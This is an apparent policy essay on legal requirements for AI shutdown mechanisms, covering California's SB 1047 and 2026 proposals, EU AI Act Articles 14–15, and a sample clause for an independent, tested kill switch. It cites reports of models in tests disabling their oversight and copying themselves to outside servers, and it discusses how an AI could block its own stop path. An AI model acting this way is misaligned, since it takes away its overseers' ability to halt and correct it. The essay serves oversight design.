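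California's legislature passed a bill called SB 1047 in 2024. According to the California State Assembly, it would have required developers of the largest AI models to implement shutdown capabilities and have their safeguards audited by outsiders. The bill defined a "full shutdown" to include training a model as well as running the model and any modified versions under the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that a law based on the size and cost of models could give the public a false sense of security.

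Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, SB 1047 would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to have their own way to shut down the resources a customer used to train or run a model. A model on rented servers would then have had two stops with different owners, somewhat like two channels. But the bill did not require the stops to be independent, and both could have relied on the same cluster manager. If a developer owned its cluster, both duties would have fallen on one company.

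The report by the experts Newsom convened after the veto kept the bill's whistleblower protections but did not mention a kill switch, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*.

Newsom returned to the subject in September 2026 with Executive Order N-9-26, which asked for recommendations but did not require companies to install a stop. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) lists a mandatory emergency shutoff among the proposals under consideration. Jason Goldman, one of the four advisers, called "whether a model can be reliably shut down" one of the hardest questions in AI safety governance.

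The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 18 November. According to the summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that developers of large systems would also have to show that they can shut those systems down.

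A duty to demonstrate the stop goes further than the AI Kill Switch Act, under which the first real test of the stop could be an emergency. But an auditor who watches an engineer shut down a well-behaved model with one command learns only that the command works when nothing opposes it. The auditor would learn much more by first freezing the model's software or disabling one of two switches. The governor's summary leaves open which kind of test would count as verification.

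The California proposals address independence mainly as a quality of the auditors. The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that was not independent enough. The advisers also suggest that officials might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. IEC 62061 also has rules for the independence of people who check a design, in addition to its rules for the circuit. If the law sets no standard for the stop, even an entirely impartial auditor could approve one that the model can disable.

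The state would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on what he calls "real shutdown authority".

### Articles 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which is already law, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The reference to a safe state resembles the machinery standards.

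Article 14 does not restrict what the stop button may depend on, so a button on a web page that sends a request to the AI system's own software could qualify. The article lists oversight measures that the provider builds into the system, where technically feasible, alongside measures that the user carries out. The machinery standards also allow built-in measures but, unlike Article 14, normally require proof of separation.

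Article 15 comes closer to that by requiring high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those inside the system. Providers may use redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, but do not have to. The article also requires resilience against attacks, but only those by "unauthorised third parties". An AI system that changes its own stop path is neither unauthorised in the usual sense nor a third party. The EU's new machinery rules, by contrast, prohibit changes by the machine itself that could lead to a hazardous situation.

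Together, the two articles give an assessor some grounds for objecting to a stop that fails when the AI system crashes, but much weaker grounds for objecting to one that the system could deliberately disable. Harmonised standards, which set out technical ways to comply with the Act, could close part of this gap.

Neither article applies yet. After the 2026 amendment, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An agent that administers servers would be covered if it served as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure, but probably not if it only installed updates in an ordinary company. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce serious risks, but these duties do not include providing a stop button.

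### Whether the law should require independence

The main argument for an independence rule is that without one, a company can comply with the law by building a stop that fails in the situation the law is for. In the statement from Lieu's office on the AI Kill Switch Act, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who supports the bill, says that in controlled tests, advanced models tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. If that is a reason to require a stop, it is also a reason to require that the model be unable to reach it. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that containment may be ineffective if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. A company therefore has to separate the stop from the model in advance, because it may be too late by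 the time CISA issues an order.

Companies also have little commercial reason to do this on their own, because most customers have no way to tell a good stop function from a bad one. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another supporter, partly disagrees, arguing that developers who can shut down their agents will release products faster and win more customers, as good brakes let a car go faster. That may be true of customers who can tell the difference, and a legal standard would help the others do so.

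A law could require AI stop functions to be independent without setting a numerical limit. EN 954-1 graded machine circuits by their structure for years without using failure rates. Similarly, an inspector can check whether an agent's account can change a stop controller, without estimating how likely the agent is to try. Opponents do have a good argument against a numerical limit, which is that nobody knows how to measure independence for AI. No beta factor exists for a pair of AI safeguards, so a law could not sensibly demand PL e.

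The worry that a fixed design would become outdated is more serious. A law requiring a contactor in the cable to every server rack would accomplish little in data centres with batteries inside the racks, and it might keep companies from using better switches later. Paul's warning about rushing applies most clearly to rules of this kind. Legislators can avoid much of the problem by requiring a result, as ISO 13850 does when it requires an emergency stop to be available at all times, and leaving the components to technical standards. Companies would then be less sure what complies. The AI Kill Switch Act already provides for annual updates to its rules, which would make errors easier to correct.

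Shutdown powers are also dangerous themselves. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) points to the risk for businesses that depend on a model the government might switch off. Under the draft, a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the Secretary has five days to respond. The order stays in force during that time, and if the Secretary doesn't respond by the deadline, the request fails. A mistaken shutdown could last a week before the company got to court, unless officials noticed the mistake sooner.

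An independence rule increases the danger of misuse in one respect, because a stop that no software can block will also work for a thief with the right key or an official who abuses the power. Anyone near a press can hit its emergency stop, because a false alarm stops production for only a few minutes. Allowing the same access would be reckless for a model that hospitals and banks use. Access to an AI stop has to be more limited, which also makes the stop slower to use.

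But most of this objection is about who may order a shutdown, and legislators can settle that separately from whether the stop must be independent. Kennedy's approach would leave the decision to companies. A law could combine that with a strict independence rule, so that companies had a working stop that the government had no power to use. The AI Kill Switch Act as drafted would permit the opposite, broad government powers over a stop that the model can disable, which has the dangers of a shutdown power without the protection.

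Britain's government has rejected calls for an AI kill switch. According to the headline of Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026), the reason is that superintelligent systems would still come from the United States. A British switch could not stop a model in Texas, and a country that restrained its own developers might fall behind. This argument has some force against a purely national law, but less against a rule for data centres in Britain, where a stop would at least reach the copies running there. It does not address whether a stop should be independent once a country decides to have one.

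Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that the harder problem is knowing what evidence justifies a shutdown, who has the authority to act, and whether anyone has tested the procedure. An independence rule would not settle what evidence justifies a shutdown. But the clause that requires independence should also require testing, because an untested claim of independence gives little assurance.

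### What a testable clause could look like

The following wording is an illustration modelled on machinery standards. It does not come from any law, bill or standard, and the time limits are only examples.

1. A person can stop the AI system, and every program it has started on the operator's computers, within five minutes of giving the command, whatever state the system and its software are in.
2. Nothing that the AI system can use or change, including its accounts, networks and programs, can block, delay or undo the stop.
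3. The stop has two channels. No single fault and no single stolen password can disable both.
4. The stop stays in force until a person resets it on site.
5. The operator confirms every stop by a means that the AI system cannot alter.
6. The operator tests the stop before first use, after every change to it and at least every three months. An outside assessor attends one test a year.
7. If a test fails, the operator shuts down the AI system until the stop works again.

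An assessor could check most of these requirements without understanding the model:

| Requirement | Possible test | Closest machinery rule |
|---|---|---|
| Works in any state | Freeze the cluster manager and the agent's software, then give the command | An emergency stop is available at all times |
| Out of the system's reach | Give a test team all of the agent's passwords and a week to prevent the stop | Safety software is protected against corruption |
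| Two channels | Disable each channel in turn and stop the system with the other | A single fault does not disable the stop |
| Stays in force | Leave automatic restarts switched on and check that nothing starts again | Only a person can reset the stop |
| Trustworthy confirmation | Falsify the list of running programs and see whether staff notice | Mirror contacts show that a contactor has opened |
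| Shutdown after a failed test | Disconnect one switch and check that the system cannot restart | An open feedback loop prevents a restart |

The stop for two racks in the example would fail the clause's first requirement, because programs that the agent had already started on the other 492 servers would keep running. To comply, the company would need to put switches on every rack or confine the agent's programs to the two racks. It would also need spare capacity to keep its services running during tests. A legislator might reasonably limit the clause to systems with broad administrator rights, since an agent that only books travel does not justify the expense.

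The test of the agent's reach is the weakest, because a very capable agent with months to prepare might find a way to prevent the stop even if a team of people could not do so in a week. The assessor should therefore also check that the stop path is out-of-band. The last requirement, that the operator shut down the model after a failed test, gives the operator of a profitable model a strong reason to make the tests easy, so an outsider has to attend some of them.

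The AI Kill Switch Act could accommodate such a clause within its existing structure. CISA could publish it among the voluntary standards or make it binding through the rule on technical capability. Congress could take that choice away from CISA by adding the second requirement to the bill in a single sentence.
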